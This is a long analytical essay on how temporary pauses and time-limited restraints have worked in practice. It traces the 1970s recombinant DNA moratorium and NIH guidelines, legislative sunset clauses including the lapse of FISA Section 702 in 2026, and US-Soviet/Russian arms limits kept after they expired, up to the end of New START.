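Existing containment was not good enough for three kinds of experiment: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of organisms that could make harmful products. The pause on these experiments therefore continued, again without an end date.

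### An example: cloning bird DNA

At the time, a biologist looking for a bird gene usually ran a "shotgun" experiment, which meant cutting up all of the bird's DNA, inserting the fragments into many bacteria and searching for the bacterium with the right gene. Under the Berg letter, the biologist only had to think carefully before starting.

The scientists at Asilomar reasoned that DNA from warm-blooded animals is more likely than DNA from other animals or plants to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Because nobody knows in advance what each fragment in a shotgun experiment contains, the scientists required shotgun experiments with this DNA to use a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and vector combination shown to grow poorly outside it.

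NIH then turned this into rules that combine physical and biological containment levels, which Singer (1977) sets out in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. The four physical levels, P1 to P4, range from ordinary good practice to an isolated maximum-security laboratory. The three biological levels, EK1 to EK3, apply to the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK1 uses the ordinary strain with suitable vectors, EK2 uses a further weakened version that has passed laboratory tests, and EK3 uses one that has also passed tests in animals or people. Experiments with bird DNA require P3 and EK2.

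According to the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, no more than one cell in 100 million in an EK2 system may maintain the foreign DNA under natural conditions. If a billion bacteria escaped, the foreign DNA would be expected to persist in at most about ten. The P3 laboratory makes such an escape less likely.

The biologist can lower the requirement by removing some of the uncertainty. If the bird gene makes up at least 99 percent of the DNA before the biologist joins it to the vector, and there is evidence that no harmful genes are present, either level may drop one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. The table compares this experiment with others.

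| DNA to be inserted into *E. coli* | Berg letter, 1974 | Asilomar, 1975 | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of a bird's DNA, in fragments | Weigh carefully | Moderate-risk laboratory, weakened host-vector combination | P3 and EK2 |
| One purified, harmless bird gene | Weigh carefully | Low-risk laboratory, existing vectors | P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1 |
| The DNA of SV40 | Defer | Moderate-risk laboratory, weakened host-vector combination | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
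| The diphtheria toxin gene | Defer | Defer | Barred |

The rules that followed the pause covered work that the pause had never stopped. A biologist who could have cloned bird DNA freely in the autumn of 1974 had to wait for a weakened strain after Asilomar. By January 1977, NIH had certified only a handful of EK2 systems and no EK3 systems.

### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

An NIH advisory committee took sixteen months to turn the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines. Most of the letters it received about the July 1975 draft criticized it as too lax, and the final version, issued on 23 June 1976, was stricter than the Asilomar statement. NIH barred six classes of experiment. Three came from Asilomar, and NIH added the deliberate release of modified organisms, some work with plant diseases, and the transfer of drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally,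 if this could make a drug useless.

Compliance with the guidelines was a condition of NIH grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazard of their experiments and certify that they had the right facilities. A committee at each institution checked the equipment, and the NIH panels that judged the science also reviewed the safety plan. Other federal agencies adopted the rules for the work they funded. Private companies did not have to follow them, and bills in Congress to bind companies never became law.

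The drafters set containment high at the start and required a review at least once a year. If a review changed nothing, the restrictions stayed in place, so those who wanted to relax them had to produce the evidence. By contrast, the suspension of nuclear tests that Eisenhower offered in 1958 would end unless the parties made progress. One question about the draft guidelines was whether a two-year limit on using EK1 would push laboratories to develop safer strains, but the version Singer summarises has no such limit.

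NIH made major changes to the guidelines in December 1978 and from then on revised them roughly every three months. The advisory committee also gained a broader membership that month, and NIH lowered containment levels in January 1980 (Congressional Research Service, 1982). *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, good high schools taught them, and millions had been done without a documented hazard to public health. The record after NIH relaxed the rules is better evidence that the original risk was low than the earlier record, which proves little because containment may have prevented harm.

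### Did every laboratory observe the pause?

Berg and Singer, who both helped organise the conference, call the moratorium "universally observed" but cite no evidence. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same two words, also without evidence, so it is hard to count as independent confirmation. Neither account mentions a breach, but the pause had no inspectors and no duty to report, so a violation could easily have escaped notice.

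Colleagues in the same laboratory were the most likely to notice a violation. Scientists who supplied plasmids also had some warning, since Berg had already learned from requests who was planning tumour virus work, but a laboratory that already had its plasmids did not need to ask. Publishing during the pause would also have exposed a violator, but a researcher could have done a deferred experiment in the winter of 1974 and presented it as new work the following summer.

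Funders had more power than they visibly used. Fredrickson, who as director of NIH issued the 1976 guidelines, describes NIH as a major source of money for molecular biology in the United States that also gave some grants to European laboratories. The Medical Research Council largely supported the leading British laboratories. Anyone who defied the pause would soon have had to apply to one of these bodies for more money, and reviewers from the same small field would have judged the application. But NIH attached containment rules to its grants only after the pause was over. Journals played a similar part. *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's *Proceedings* all printed the Berg letter, but NIH did not announce until June 1976 that it would ask editors to request details of containment from authors.

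The pause was also easy to comply with. It was short and left much of the field open, and a scientist who broke it risked having the result condemned instead of praised. Full compliance is therefore plausible, but no one has shown it. The organisers had drafted a section on monitoring for the provisional statement, but the participants never discussed it. It survived only as *Appendix J*, by Singer, Baltimore and colleagues, which sets out a model for monitoring compliance with containment rules.

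In early 1977, two years after the voluntary pause ended, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH guidelines by using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified in an attempt to clone the rat insulin gene. Later violations like this one are easy to confuse with breaches of the pause. The case still shows that scientists in this field sometimes broke safety rules, which is a reason for some doubt about the earlier record of compliance.

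### The Cambridge moratorium

In July 1976, two weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend all P3 and P4 experiments in the city for three months while a review board of local residents studied the risks. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, which some of its own scientists opposed.

The board had not finished when the three months ran out, so the council extended the moratorium. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research proceed with some safeguards beyond NIH's, and in February the council replaced the moratorium with an ordinance based on those recommendations. The ordinance bound everyone in the city, including private companies.

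Cambridge's pause had an end date, which the Berg letter lacked, but the date mattered less than the board's report. When the report wasn't ready by that date, the council extended the pause. This was easy because the council alone had imposed the pause and could renew it by a simple vote. The residents on the board had no stake in the research, yet they reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar.

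### Criticisms and replies

Many critics in the 1970s objected that scientists were making policy on a matter of public concern. At Asilomar, many of those who voted to end the pause wanted to do the experiments, and thirteen of the fourteen members of the NIH committee in July 1976 came from science or medicine. Daniel Callahan, a philosopher who commented on the draft guidelines, argued that there was a moral obligation to do no harm but none to do the research, and that the benefit of the doubt should go to the worriers. He still found the guidelines reasonable and prudent. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist, was less satisfied and warned that modified organisms would escape and that nobody could recall them, whereas a factory can stop making a dangerous chemical.

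Berg and Singer reply that the public debate produced a consensus for a measured approach, and that scientists avoided restrictive national legislation because they had been open about the risks. They are defending the outcome more than the way the conference chose its members. The public took part mainly after Asilomar, through NIH hearings and councils like the one in Cambridge.

Others complained that the conference ignored the ethics of altering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer answer that the organisers left these questions out on purpose, because time was short and such uses were speculative in 1975, while a laboratory accident could have happened at any moment. The programme did include a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the conference's recommendations deal with safety. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in four days. It also left questions about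 the technology's wider uses unresolved when the pause ended.

Some scientists thought the pause itself was a mistake. Fredrickson writes that by restricting themselves, scientists put at risk the freedom their work depended on, and he describes half a decade of recriminations, with bills in Congress and attempts to stop the research in court. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Berg hesitated when asked whether he regretted speaking out. "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," he said, but he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again. People calling for pauses in virus research, genome editing and artificial intelligence have been more confident in using Asilomar as a model.

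The conference also had no session on biological weapons. The organisers were worried about accidents, and they kept off limits experiments whose products might escape, such as cloning toxin genes. Those limits would also have hindered some weapons work, but only among scientists willing to follow them. By September 1976, NIH had listed "possible deliberate misuse" among the issues the research raised, in a draft environmental impact statement titled *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*. The organisers of an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 made pathogen research and biological weapons one of its main themes.

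## Sunset clauses in legislation since 1976: how often laws expire

The Cambridge council could extend its moratorium with a single vote. A state or national law is usually harder to renew, because two chambers and an executive have to agree. In 1976, the year the Cambridge moratorium began, Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the United States. It set dates on which state agencies would close unless legislators voted to keep them. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) reports that half the states eventually passed some version of such a law. The campaign group Common Cause helped lead the movement, which aimed to eliminate agencies and regulations that were no longer useful.

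Temporary laws existed long before 1976. By the 1770s most American colonial legislatures had a standing committee to report on which temporary laws needed renewal. Gersen, a law professor, writes that an "overwhelming portion" of the legislation Congress enacts contains clauses limiting its duration, although lawyers long ignored these clauses.

### Laws, agencies and budgets

When a law expires, the legal position usually goes back to what it was before, so people may resume an activity the law restrained, and the government loses any power the law gave it. A pause with an end date is a restraint, but many of the best-known American sunset clauses cover government powers, so lessons from them have to be reversed before they apply to a pause.

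Texas adopted a system of agency sunset reviews in 1977. The law gives most state agencies an abolition date, usually twelve years away. Before that date, a commission of mostly legislators studies the agency and recommends that the legislature continue, merge or abolish it. If the legislature doesn't pass a bill to continue the agency, the agency has a year to wind down. Most agencies that are reviewed continue under revised rules.

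The abolition date also gives leverage to anyone who can block the renewal bill. In 2017 the Texas legislature finished its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, though hardly anyone wanted to abolish it. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the state senate, had held back the renewal to force action on unrelated bills, including one on public toilets. The governor then called a special session, where legislators postponed the board's abolition.

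An expired spending authorisation has the weakest effect. Congress normally passes one law that authorises a programme's funding, often for a few years, and a separate law each year that provides the money. If the authorisation expires, Congress can and regularly does still provide the money. House rules discourage this, but the House can waive them. A programme can therefore continue for decades after its authorisation expires.

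### How much the default matters

Gersen argues that the default at expiry matters a great deal because passing any law is so difficult. To see how much it matters, suppose a law restrains some technology, and the House, the Senate and the president each independently favour keeping the restraint with probability 0.8. This ignores Congress's power to override a veto.

If the restraint has a sunset clause, all three must agree to renew it, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. If it comes up for renewal a second time at the same odds, its chance of surviving both votes is about 26 percent. If the restraint is permanent, all three must agree to repeal it. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, so the restraint survives more than 99 percent of the time.

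Independence is an extreme assumption. If one party controls all three and they always agree, the restraint has an 80 percent chance of surviving under either rule. The default therefore matters most when government is divided.

Elbridge Gerry made much the same point in the First Congress during a debate over import duties, arguing that without an end date, the president or a single house could block repeal. James Madison proposed an end date for the duties, and Congress adopted it.

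Alexander Hamilton gave another reason for end dates in the *Federalist Papers*. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, which he argued would force Congress to reconsider the army regularly and give the opposition a chance to alert the public. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. Legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one and then examine it less closely at renewal, in which case a bad policy could last longer as a series of temporary laws.

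Gersen generally favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks. Legislators know little when such a risk first appears, and alarm can distort their judgment, so an expiry date lets them decide again with better information. Koremenos makes a similar case for treaties with an end date.

### What became of some temporary laws

Gersen's historical examples show several endings.

| Law | First term | Outcome |
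|---|---|---|
| English law letting honest bankrupts clear their debts, 1705 | 3 years | Parliament continued it several times, then folded it into a new law in 1732 |
| Maryland law on rents owed to the colony's proprietor, 1717 | Temporary | The legislature re-enacted it repeatedly until the lower house refused in 1733 |
| US Bankruptcy Act, 1800 | 5 years | Congress repealed it after three years |
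| US Federal Energy Administration, 1974 | About 2 years | Congress extended its life to the end of 1977 |
| US law on independent counsels, who investigate senior officials, 1978 | 5 years | Congress renewed it several times, then let it lapse |
| US law protecting retired workers' medical benefits in bankruptcy, 1986 | Temporary | Congress made it permanent |

Gersen chose these cases to show how varied temporary laws are, so they can't be used to estimate how often such laws expire. Counting only lapses at the first deadline would be misleading, because the independent counsel law survived several deadlines before it ended and the Bankruptcy Act never reached its first. The Maryland law ended because one chamber refused to renew it, though one chamber alone could not have repealed a permanent law.

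A 1998 law placed a moratorium on state taxes on internet access in the US, restraining tax authorities rather than companies. Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016, when internet providers and their customers had relied on the exemption for almost two decades.

### Do sunset clauses win over opponents?

Supporters of a controversial law often offer a sunset clause as a concession, which gives opponents a second chance to fight the law. Supporters may accept that risk if they expect the law to work well during the trial period, or expect its beneficiaries to lobby for renewal.

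Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested whether such clauses change people's minds. They randomly assigned 1,639 US adults to read about a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. It had no sunset clause, one with a fixed date, or one that made expiry depend on an evaluation. Each of the eighteen versions had about ninety readers.

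Sunset clauses did not raise support overall. Liberals were more willing to support conservative laws with a sunset clause, whether it used a fixed date or an evaluation. They also thought better of the sponsors' intentions and were more confident that a future Congress would change the law if it failed. Conservatives gave the sponsors of liberal laws slightly more credit for good intentions, but their support did not change. Underhill and Ayres call this one-sided concession a "sucker" effect and suggest that frequent use of sunset clauses could gradually shift legislation in a conservative direction.

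The finding is suggestive at best, because it depends on differences between subgroups, covers two health topics in the autumn of 2019, and comes from ordinary adults who had nothing to negotiate. Underhill and Ayres offer their explanations as hypotheses, one being that liberals care more about evidence that a policy works. They also cite earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. Both results could be true, because legislators might value a second vote even if it doesn't sway the public. But people proposing a pause can't count on an end date to win over its opponents.

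### The assault weapons ban and the Patriot Act

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, with a sunset clause of ten years. The ban exempted weapons and magazines that people already owned. Of the well-known American laws with sunset clauses, this one most resembles a pause, because it restrained private activity that could resume when the law expired.

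In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban for another ten years, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby then turned against the amended bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. The House never passed an extension. A permanent ban would have stayed in force through these votes, but this one expired that September, even though a majority of senators had voted to keep it. Manufacturers could then sell the banned models again, except where state law prohibited them.

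The Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, gave investigators new surveillance powers. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made fourteen permanent in March 2006. It set new end dates for the two most disputed, which allowed investigators to demand business records and to follow a suspect from one phone to another without a new court order. A third power, over suspected terrorists with no known link to a foreign group, had its own end date.

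Congress extended these three powers repeatedly, apart from a brief lapse in 2015. All three lapsed again on 15 March 2020 and were not renewed. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills that year, and President Donald Trump threatened a veto. Investigators could still use the powers in investigations begun before the lapse. The fourteen permanent provisions needed no vote in 2020. Congress had removed their expiry dates in 2006, when the attacks were still recent and the administration was pressing hard for renewal.

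### Section 702 and the deadlines of 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed US intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had almost 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and critics want the government to get a warrant before searching for those messages. Congress enacted the section in 2008 with an end date and set a new one at every renewal.

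Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that these renewals show the benefits of forced deliberation. Some evidence supports this. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal procedures for approving searches into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. The vote can't explain the whole drop, because the FBI already had these procedures before Congress adopted them. But the approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to tighten them.

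The 2024 renewal ran until 20 April 2026. Trump and Republican leaders wanted another eighteen months without changes, and House Republicans proposed five years with some revisions. Associated Press' *Trump signs bill extending controversial surveillance powers until April 30* (2026) reports that both plans failed and Congress settled for a ten-day extension. Trump signed it two days before the deadline.

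House leaders then got a three-year renewal through the House by adding a ban on a central bank digital currency, but Senate leaders said it could not pass their chamber. On 30 April Congress extended the authority again, to 12 June. The Senate agreed without a recorded vote and the House by 261 to 111, according to the Associated Press's *Congress approves short-term extension of divisive US surveillance program hours before expiration* (2026).

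Congress did not reach a deal in the six extra weeks. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats turned against an extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. On 5 June, the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House's three-year bill. An extension failed in the House on 11 June, and the authority expired the next day for the first time since 2008.

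Collection continued after the law expired because the 2008 law has a savings clause. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the clause keeps any order or directive issued under section 702 in force until its own expiry date. The surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March 2026, a month before the first deadline. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, calculates that this approval lasts until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law expired.

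Companies might have refused to cooperate with an expired law. They risk fines of $250,000 a day if they do, Michigan Public (2026) reports, and the court has thirty days to rule on a challenge. The court faced a similar question in 2008, when an earlier surveillance law expired, and ruled that directives issued under it remained binding. But Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, warned that lawsuits might interrupt collection at least temporarily (Shutt, 2026, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*).

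Five months later, in November, Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. His testimony is described in Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026), a newsletter that relays reporting by The Intercept. Clayton was arguing for renewal, so he had little reason to understate the lapse's effect.

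If Congress hasn't acted when the court's approval runs out, the agencies will generally need an order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They may also look for another legal basis. A week before the lapse, Grassley and the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap.

### What makes renewal likely

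Laws tend to survive their deadlines when organised groups would lose something definite. Underhill and Ayres give the example of the 2017 tax cuts. Congress set most of the individual income tax cuts to expire in December 2025, which helped reduce the law's official ten-year cost from a projected $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics said at the time that this hid the true cost, because a later Congress would probably extend the cuts. Letting them lapse would have raised taxes for millions of voters at once, and in July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent.

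A restraint on technology usually lacks such defenders. The companies waiting to resume know exactly what it costs them, but the people it protects from an accident seldom know that it does. The assault weapons ban had the same problem, and its sunset clause meant that the less organised side had to win every vote. Surveillance powers benefit the intelligence agencies, which are well placed to defend them, yet even these powers were not renewed on time in 2020 and 2026.

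Supporters can also attach a renewal to a bill that Congress can't easily reject. By November 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports section 702, thought this was the only way to restore it that year. The obvious candidate was the annual defence bill. More than two dozen civil society groups objected in a letter, described in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, because members would have to accept the surveillance power or vote against the whole defence bill, with no separate vote on requiring a warrant. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that supporters wanted to act before newly elected progressives arrived in January. In early December negotiators were still working on the defence bill, and nobody had announced whether it would include section 702.

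Bundling a renewal with other measures works only if support for the whole package outweighs opposition to its disputed parts. One renewal was combined with the gun makers' bill in 2004 and another with the digital currency ban in 2026. Each might have passed on its own, but one side refused the combined package.

Savings clauses reduce the effects of a lapse, so they probably make one more likely. On the eve of expiry, EPIC, a privacy group that wanted reforms, wrote in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) that surveillance would continue regardless. A legislator who believed this could vote against the extension without expecting to be blamed for an attack.

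The same device could make the end of a pause less abrupt. Suppose a five-year law lets a regulator suspend risky experiments for two years at a time, and a savings clause keeps each suspension in force until its end date. A suspension issued in the last month of the fifth year would run almost to the end of the seventh, even if the legislature did not renew the law. That would give legislators nearly two years to settle a dispute before anyone could resume the experiments. But it would also let a regulator prolong the pause beyond the term the legislature chose, much as the surveillance court's approval in March 2026 prolonged section 702.

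## Nuclear arms limits observed after expiry, 1977–2026

The agreements limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons had no savings clause, but both governments kept to some of the limits for about nine years after these stopped being binding. The limits were looser than a full moratorium because both countries could still build and replace weapons below the ceilings.

The agreements covered strategic weapons, which are heavy bombers and missiles that can reach the other country. The missiles are based in silos, on trucks and in submarines. Early agreements limited launchers (silos, submarine tubes and bombers) because satellites can photograph them. Later agreements also limited warheads.

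### SALT I and the parallel statements of 1977

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at the number each side had built or begun, 1,054 for the United States and roughly 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It also capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet limits were higher, but the United States had more bombers, which the agreement didn't cover, and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. Many senators would have rejected unequal limits in a permanent treaty but accepted them for five years, much as Koremenos's theory of end dates would predict.

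The agreement was due to expire on 3 October 1977 unless a fuller one replaced it first, and the negotiators did not finish the replacement in time. On 23 September Secretary of State Cyrus Vance declared that the United States intended to do nothing inconsistent with the agreement or with the goals of the talks, provided that the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. Moscow issued a statement in nearly the same words within days. Neither statement set a new end date. American law does not let a president alone commit the country to arms limits, so a formal extension would have needed the approval of Congress, which a statement of intent did not require.

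Unlike the promises that began the 1958 test moratorium, which differed in length and conditions, the 1977 promises matched. Both sides made them before the old agreement expired, so each knew what the other would do afterward. The continuing talks also gave each side a reason to keep observing the limits.

Monitoring did not change, because the agreement had never provided for inspections. Each country relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts, known as national technical means. The agreement prohibited deliberate concealment and interference with these systems, and both rules continued under the 1977 statements. The Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed compliance in private, also continued because it served the missile defence treaty, which had not expired. The commission had already proved useful in 1976, when the Soviet Union admitted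 there that it was late in dismantling some old launchers and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until it had caught up.

After 1977, the Soviet Union kept retiring older missile submarines as new ones entered service. The two countries informally observed the SALT I limits until 1986, when the United States abandoned them along with the SALT II limits.

### SALT II and the promise not to undercut it

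Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 strategic launchers at first and 2,250 by the end of 1981. It would also have limited missiles with several independently aimed warheads and bombers with long-range cruise missiles to a combined 1,320. The treaty was to run until 31 December 1985. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put it aside, and it never entered into force.

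Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but in 1981 his administration said it would do nothing to undercut existing agreements, including that treaty, as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. *End of New START* (Sokov, 2026) credits this arrangement with preserving some stability while the two sides negotiated a successor.

A commitment not to "undercut" a treaty is vaguer than a commitment to obey it. The Soviet Union had 2,504 strategic launchers when it signed the treaty, so full compliance would have meant dismantling about 250 of them by the end of 1981. It did not do so, because the treaty was not in force. The two governments observed some of the limits but never agreed on which ones.

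Disputes over compliance soon followed, and the most serious concerned a Soviet missile known in the West as the SS-25. SALT II allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. A modernised version of an old missile did not count as new if its length, diameter, launch weight and throw-weight (the weight it can carry towards a target) stayed within 5 percent of the original's. The Soviet Union had already declared another missile as its one new type, and described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, a design from the 1960s. The United States said the throw-weight had grown by far more than 5 percent.

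If the old missile could carry 600 kilograms, its successor could carry at most 630. An analyst who can estimate throw-weight only to within 10 percent could put a missile that carries exactly 630 kilograms anywhere between 567 and 693, and has to estimate the old missile's capacity too. Determining whether the new missile exceeded the limit required better data, and the best source was telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight.

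The Soviet Union encoded most of its telemetry. SALT II prohibited encoding only where it impeded verification, so Soviet officials asked which measurements the Americans needed. The United States declined to say, because the answer would have revealed what its listening posts could pick up. Each side could therefore blame the other for the lack of evidence.

Moscow also objected to the shelters that American crews had put over missile silos during construction work, and it argued that the missiles the United States began deploying in Western Europe in 1983 circumvented SALT II.

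The Standing Consultative Commission could discuss these charges but could not rule on them, since it acted only by agreement between the two governments. Ratifying SALT II would not have changed this, because the treaty relied on the same commission. But a party to a treaty in force has to justify leaving it, whereas the promises of the 1980s depended on the other side's restraint, which each government judged for itself. No one had settled how many violations, or how serious, would end the arrangement. The accumulating accusations made it easier for American opponents of the limits to argue that only the United States was keeping to them.

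Reagan sent Congress his first formal report on Soviet violations in January 1984. In June 1985 he still retired a missile submarine to make room for a new one under the SALT limits. The treaty's original end date passed that December without a change of policy. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would in future base the size of its forces on the Soviet threat rather than the SALT limits. The United States also retired two more old submarines, officially to save money, which kept it under the limits for a few more months.

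On 28 November 1986 the US Air Force put into service its 131st bomber equipped with cruise missiles. The United States also had 550 land-based and 640 submarine-based missiles with multiple warheads, so the total came to 1,321, one over the limit.

The Reagan administration argued that continuing to observe the limits would reward Soviet cheating. Critics in Congress replied that the Soviet Union had active missile production lines and could expand its arsenal faster than the United States if the limits disappeared. In December Moscow said it would keep to the limits for the time being, and the surge the critics feared did not follow. Washington had substantial evidence that the SS-25 violated the limits, but it was not forced to abandon them, and had itself observed them for two years after the first report. Exceeding the SALT II limits broke no legal obligation because the treaty had never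 been binding.

### START I and the gap of 2009–2011

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads, counted by agreed rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It entered into force on 5 December 1994 for fifteen years. Unlike the SALT agreements, it gave each side the right to inspect the other's bases, exchange detailed data and receive most test telemetry unencoded.

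The parties could have extended START I by five years but preferred to replace it. Sokov writes that George W. Bush's administration had no interest in arms control, so talks began only in the summer of 2009, under Barack Obama. On 4 December, the day before expiry, Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, the Russian president, said their countries would continue to work together "in the spirit of" START. The statements of 1977 had been more specific, referring to every provision of the old agreement.

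Inspections stopped, and the American monitors stationed at a missile factory in Votkinsk went home. Each side still had satellites, and a separate 1988 agreement still required advance notice of long-range missile launches. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) quotes General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, as telling Congress in June 2010 that without a new treaty "we have no insight into what they're doing". He was asking the Senate to approve the treaty's successor and probably overstated the point, since satellites could still count launchers.

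A 2002 treaty remained in force during the gap, but its limit of 2,200 deployed warheads per side applied only at the end of 2012, and it added no verification. Neither side came near START I's limit of 1,600 missiles and bombers, but Russia used the gap to put the Yars, a mobile missile with several warheads, into service. START I restricted adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and some American analysts regarded the Yars as a version of an older single-warhead missile.

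The gap lasted fourteen months and did little visible damage. Both governments wanted a new treaty and were close to having one. An obvious build-up in 2010 might have led the Senate to reject the treaty, which it approved by 71 votes to 26 that December.

### New START: extension, suspension and doubt

The new treaty, New START, entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Liang and Kimball explain that this last limit was meant to make a breakout harder by preventing either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers.

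The treaty had a ten-year term and could be extended once, by up to five years. In 2020 the first Trump administration resisted an extension while it tried to bring China into the talks. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed on the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline. Sokov thinks keeping the treaty in force beyond that would probably have required a new vote in the Senate, where a two-thirds majority was unlikely.

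Verification ended years before the limits did. The United States and Russia suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sharing data, but said it would stay within the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data. In the last full exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420.

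Sokov reports that Russia relied on Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. He writes that a state may suspend a treaty at any time, without giving a reason, unless the treaty forbids it. This reading is doubtful because Article 72 describes the effects of a suspension. The right to suspend is covered by Article 57, which requires either a provision in the treaty or the consent of all parties. Other articles allow suspension on particular grounds, such as a serious breach by the other side, but a state must then justify the suspension.

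In June 2023, the Biden administration offered to hold talks without preconditions on a framework to follow New START (Madhani, 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*). Moscow refused to separate arms control from the war in Ukraine.

In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limit on a large scale. Inspections might have shown whether there was a small excess, but none were taking place.

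### Putin's offer and Trump's answer

On 22 September 2025 Putin said that Russia was prepared to keep to New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States acted "in a similar spirit". Liang (2025), in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, notes that Putin did not ask for an agreement or even an American announcement. He did say that American preparations to put missile interceptors in space could end the arrangement. After the year, Russia would decide whether to continue. The proposal did not include inspections, and Sokov thinks Russia would have refused to restore them.

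Trump called the proposal a "good idea" but never formally answered it. He later said "if it expires, it expires" and promised a better agreement. On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, he wrote that the United States should instead work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

Trump's officials gave two main reasons. One was China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The other was that New START left out Russia's many shorter-range nuclear weapons. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, called Russia's lead in those weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". China refused to join talks until the United States and Russia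 made deeper cuts. Trump himself had told The New York Times in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China.

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia could pull ahead in a race to load more warheads onto existing missiles. Sokov considered Putin's offer largely symbolic but saw no clear drawback in accepting it. He expected new programmes on either side to have little effect on the strategic balance for several years. If so, a one-year pledge would hardly have weakened the American response to China. The stronger American objection was the lack of verification, since Washington would have had to take Russia's word for a warhead count that it already suspected was slightly above the limit.

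It is unclear whether the two sides nearly reached an informal deal. Axios reported that their envoys, in Abu Dhabi for talks on Ukraine, had discussed observing the limits for at least six months. The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends* quotes Axios as saying they were "closing in on a deal". Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, confirmed that they had discussed arms control but said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere". American officials confirmed only that regular contacts between the two militaries, suspended in 2021, would resume.

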